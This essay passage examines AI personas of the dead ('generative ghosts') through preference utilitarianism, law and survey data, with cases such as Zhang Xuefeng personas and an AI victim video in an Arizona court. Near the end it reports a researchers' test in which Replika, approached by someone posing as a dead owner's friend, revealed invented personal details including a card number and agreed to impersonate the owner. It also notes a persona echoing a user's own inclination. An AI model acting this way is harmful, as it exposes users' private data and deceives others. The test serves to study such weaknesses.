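A system that only finds and quotes relevant passages leaves the interpretation to the trustee. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made such a chatbot to preserve the memory of his dead father, Fred. "Fredbot" answers questions only with exact quotations from the papers Fred left behind, according to *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024). Morris and Brubaker expected that people would soon make more ambitious agents that produce new statements in a dead person's character, even about events after the death. They called these agents generative ghosts and suggested that one might help settle disputes about what a will means.

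### A wish that nobody held

Suppose Ada's family makes a generative ghost from her letters, and the trustee asks it whether the neighbours may have a yearly guided tour. It replies, in her style, that she would never allow it.

Ada may have thought about tours and hated the idea without writing it down. Or she may have had a more general wish that covers tours, such as that no stranger should ever see the garden. In either case, the ghost's answer is a guess about a preference she really had. But if she never considered tours and nothing she wanted settled the matter, the ghost would probably still give a fluent answer, and that answer would express a preference she never held.

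A preference utilitarian shouldn't count this new preference as Ada's, because the theory counts preferences that belong to somebody, and this one never belonged to her. If the AI had preferences of its own, they might count, but as the AI's. Counting whatever a ghost says would also let its owners create as many wishes as they liked by asking it more questions.

A guess about a preference that Ada did hold is different, because it can serve as evidence. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that she was against tours with a strength of 10, a 30 per cent chance that she was in favour with the same strength, and a 10 per cent chance that she had no view. The expected strength of her opposition is then

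$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 3$$

If the neighbours' wishes for a tour add up to 5, the tour should go ahead. But a ghost that gives only Ada's likeliest answer will give "never", and a trustee who treats that as her settled wish will count it as 10 and keep the gate locked. He would do better to ask the model how probable each answer is than to ask it to speak as Ada.

Some preference utilitarians count what people would want if they were better informed, and CEV starts from a similar idea. On this view, it may not matter that Ada never thought about tours. Correcting a mistake in her reasoning, such as a false belief about the orchids, is fairly easy. Predicting what she would have thought about a subject she never considered is harder, because her answer might have depended on who raised it and how. The prediction should at least follow from something about Ada, not from the choice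 of model or the wording of the question, and existing personas of dead people often fail this test.

### An adviser who kept his job

Zhang Xuefeng advised Chinese families on choosing universities and degree subjects until he died on 24 March 2026. Developers soon used his books, interviews and speeches to write instructions that make an AI system answer in his character. Others trained models on transcripts of his broadcasts. Families could then ask these systems about choices Zhang had never heard of.

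In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied how people discussed these personas on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Their six searches found 472 different posts, and they analysed the 115 that were directly about Zhang personas. They also collected 773 comments and 159 replies. They looked for themes and didn't measure how common each opinion was. They also didn't compare the personas' answers with advice Zhang had given, so the study can't show how faithful the personas were. It is more useful as evidence of what else went into the answers.

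One user got results unlike the published demonstrations and partly blamed the underlying model, which suggests that the same "Zhang" can give different advice on different systems. Another thought the persona had repeated the user's own inclination in Zhang's style. Commenters pointed out that admissions rules change, and one expected the persona to be obsolete within "one or two years". When someone challenged a developer about this, he proposed collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style and using them to further train the model.

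That proposal shows why it is difficult to get fresh judgements from a dead person. The persona's advice goes out of date unless somebody updates it, and then the new advice partly reflects the updater's choices. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the advice keeps Zhang's name while other people do the judging. This may not matter much to a family choosing a university if the advice is good, but a trustee trying to find out what a dead person wanted needs that person's own judgement.

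The most detailed account in the study came from someone helping a younger sibling apply. They bought nearly 600 pages of admissions records and had an AI coding agent extract the data, which they had to check because it contained errors. They took some rules of thumb from the persona, such as weighing tuition fees against the consequences of a wrong choice and working backwards from likely jobs. The family then tested these against the student's interests, and the student made the final choice. The seller of a different service advertised individual consultation with Zhang at home, but accepted responsibility only for installation.

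People also disagreed about whether Zhang would have approved. One commenter argued that a free tool for ordinary families would fit his commitments, and another objected to people who assumed his consent. The objection seems right, because someone can want to help poorer families without wanting strangers to give advice in his name. His general values are therefore only weak evidence that he would have agreed. Several people were troubled that he could no longer refuse new work. Videos had already circulated of an AI version of him predicting exam questions, a task quite different from the one that made him famous.

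### Forgiveness in an Arizona court

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident in Arizona. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played an AI-generated video of her brother speaking to the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the figure said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

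The judge said he loved the video. He felt that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr Horcasitas" reflected the character he had heard about that day, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI delivers victim-impact statement in US* (2025). He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, about a year more than the prosecution had asked for.

The judge credited Pelkey with forgiving Horcasitas, but Wales had deliberately left forgiveness out of the video. She explained at a Harvard event that she didn't know whether her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, and that she had left out anything she wasn't sure he would say (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*).

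Pelkey may well have believed in forgiveness in general, but he had almost no chance to form a preference about how a court should treat the man who killed him. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) adds that the experience of dying might have changed his outlook, and that no data from his earlier life could include that change.

In September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing because the judge had relied on the video, which was unreliable. The state and the victim's family had argued that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). They had a point, since nobody in the courtroom thought Pelkey was really speaking, but the judge still treated the video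 as evidence of what Pelkey felt. So labelling a reconstruction as artificial may not stop people from treating it as testimony.

### Who may agree to a replica

Spitale and Germani's paper is a conceptual analysis and reports no experiment. They compare digital ghosts, their name for AI representations of the dead, along nine dimensions:

- when someone made the ghost
- who consented to it
- where the data came from
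- how people interact with it
- how closely it resembles the person, and whether it discloses that it is artificial
- what it is for
- who can use it
- who controls it
- how much it does on its own initiative

Four common types of digital simulations of the dead differ in whose consent they have. People make "legacy avatars" of themselves while alive, so their consent is explicit. Private griefbots, which mourners use to talk to someone they have lost, usually have the family's consent or none. Simulations of celebrities rarely have clear consent. Institutional avatars, such as those for museums or courts, may have consent from the person or from someone acting for them.

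Spitale and Germani recommend making a ghost only if the person chose to have one while alive. Its users should also consent, and it should draw only on data the person provided for that purpose. Heirs should be able to change it or shut it down. It should also be "archivistic rather than generative", preserving what the person left and inventing nothing. This would keep made-up statements out of the evidence of a dead person's wishes. But they accept that an AI that holds a conversation will inevitably say things the person never said, so the recommendation seems to rule out much of what people now want from these systems.

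The law gives heirs a larger role. In China, Article 994 of the Civil Code lets close relatives protect certain interests of a dead person. Shi and DiFranzo report that on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI uses that infringe these interests and on what providers must do when notified. In the United States, the rules depend on the state. *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights* (Blake, 2026) lists laws on AI replicas in Tennessee, California and Washington. California's law on replicas of the dead requires consent from whoever holds the rights, which may be a close relative or someone the person chose. It covers only people whose voice or likeness has commercial value, so it would probably protect a film star but not Ada.

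European data protection law gives the dead even less protection. The General Data Protection Regulation excludes them, though member states can make their own rules. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) also points out that the EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as content resembling "existing persons", which seems to leave out imitations of the dead.

Recent disputes show why the consent of heirs appeals to lawmakers. When fans made an AI video of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang after his death, his parents were outraged and said it "exposed scars". The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, made an AI version of him themselves. In 2025 it gave an interview to the journalist Jim Acosta as part of their campaign for gun control. Parents have a strong interest in such uses, and a preference utilitarian should count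 it. But the parents' views don't show whether Qiao would have objected to the video or whether Oliver would have agreed to the interview.

If someone left no instructions, one could argue that nobody else can consent for them. Public opinion gives this view some support. In an American survey experiment, 58 per cent of respondents found it acceptable to recreate someone digitally if the person had consented, but only 3 per cent did if the person had refused. 59 per cent opposed being recreated themselves. If most people would refuse, someone who left no instructions is more likely to have been against it than for it.

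### A survey of 2,749 people in Japan

A larger survey asked more specifically what people would allow. Van Kempen and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of the 2,749 respondents would let companies use their data commercially after death if they were paid while alive, though this figure seems to come from a subgroup rather than the full sample.

The Japanese researchers Nakagawa and Orita (2022), in *Social Survey about Publicly Opened Usages of Deceased Person’s Personal Data*, start from the view that people should handle a dead person's data in a way that preserves the person's dignity or follows their will as far as possible. A research company drew the survey's respondents from a panel of about four million people. The questionnaire listed eight uses of a person's data after death, such as letting other users read old posts, building an AI that answers questions based on those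 posts, and making parodies of the person's photographs. Respondents chose the uses they would accept if nobody was paid, if their heirs were paid, and if they themselves were paid while alive.

In the original journal article, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents would let the public read their data, and only 4 to 5 per cent would accept the AI that answers questions. About 2 per cent would accept any of the other uses. People were more willing if they received the money themselves. In that case, 19 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 would let others read their data and 11 per cent would accept the AI. That 19 per cent is probably the source of the higher figure, but it covers only the most willing age group and one kind of use.

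These results suggest that an AI shouldn't assume a silent person would have agreed to a persona, but they are weaker evidence of what any particular person wanted. The researchers warn that respondents may not have been able to imagine the uses, since few such services existed in Japan. The answers were also hard to reconcile. People who wanted companies to delete their accounts automatically were about as likely to accept the various uses as people who wanted their accounts left alone. Perhaps many respondents had no settled preference until they answered the questionnaire. If so, an AI that learned from their answers could mistake preferences formed in answering for ones they already held.

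Two in three people in the Rakuten Insight survey wanted their "digital estate" deleted after death. To learn such a person's other wishes, an AI might have to go against this one by keeping and reading the messages they wanted destroyed. An AI that gives weight to the wishes of the dead should at least look for an instruction to delete before it looks for anything else.

### When the person giving the instructions dies

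Someone may also falsely claim to speak for the dead. Van Kempen and colleagues tested how ChatGPT and the companion app Replika handled such claims. Each of the three researchers opened an account with both chatbots and gave them invented personal details, including a name, an age and a credit card number. A day later, they asked what would happen to the account after its owner's death and how the chatbot would verify the death. They also posed as a friend of the dead owner and asked the chatbot to delete the chats "in their wishes", reveal the owner's age and card number, and pretend to be the owner.

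ChatGPT referred formal requests to the company and refused to reveal the personal details or impersonate the owner. But it indicated that someone with access could have the account's chat history or memory deleted without proof of death. Replika revealed the details and agreed to the impersonation. The test was small and preliminary, and a chatbot's description of what it will do with an account may not match what the company does.

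The researchers also reviewed company policies. Google, Apple and Meta let relatives or chosen contacts manage some of a dead user's data, but they found that companies mostly deal with accounts and say little about the data's influence on AI models. Van Kempen and colleagues propose that people should be able to have their data and its influence on models deleted after death, or leave control of the data to chosen heirs, and that any other use should stay within purposes the person agreed to.

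The test with the friend also matters for an AI that satisfies preferences, because people would have a strong reason to invent wishes for the dead if the AI gave those wishes full weight. A neighbour who wanted to walk in the garden could add only 0.05 to the total by honestly stating her own preference. She could add far more by forging a letter in which Ada seemed to change her mind.

The difficulty grows when an AI already acts for someone at the time of their death. Morris and Brubaker imagined an AI copy of a person that answers their emails while they are alive and becomes a ghost when they die. Nakagawa's team at RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre, has proposed entrusting a person's digital estate to the personal AI agent that represented them in life. Such an agent might have excellent evidence of what its user wanted.

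Evidence of someone's wishes doesn't give an agent authority to carry them out. In common-law countries, a human agent's authority normally ends when the person who gave it dies, although the law often protects an agent who keeps acting without knowing of the death. Executors and trustees can act after a death because a will or a trust gives them powers of their own. It would be strange if an AI agent could keep spending a dead person's money when a human agent in the same position would have to stop.

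Suppose Ada had used an AI agent to pay her gardener and turn visitors away. Once the agent had good evidence that she was dead, it should stop acting in her name and pass its records to her executor. Those records might help the trustee a great deal, particularly if she had told the agent why she wanted the gate locked. If she had wanted the agent to go on guarding the garden, she could have asked the trustee to employ it. It would then take instructions from him, and he would still have to decide whether to let the neighbours in.
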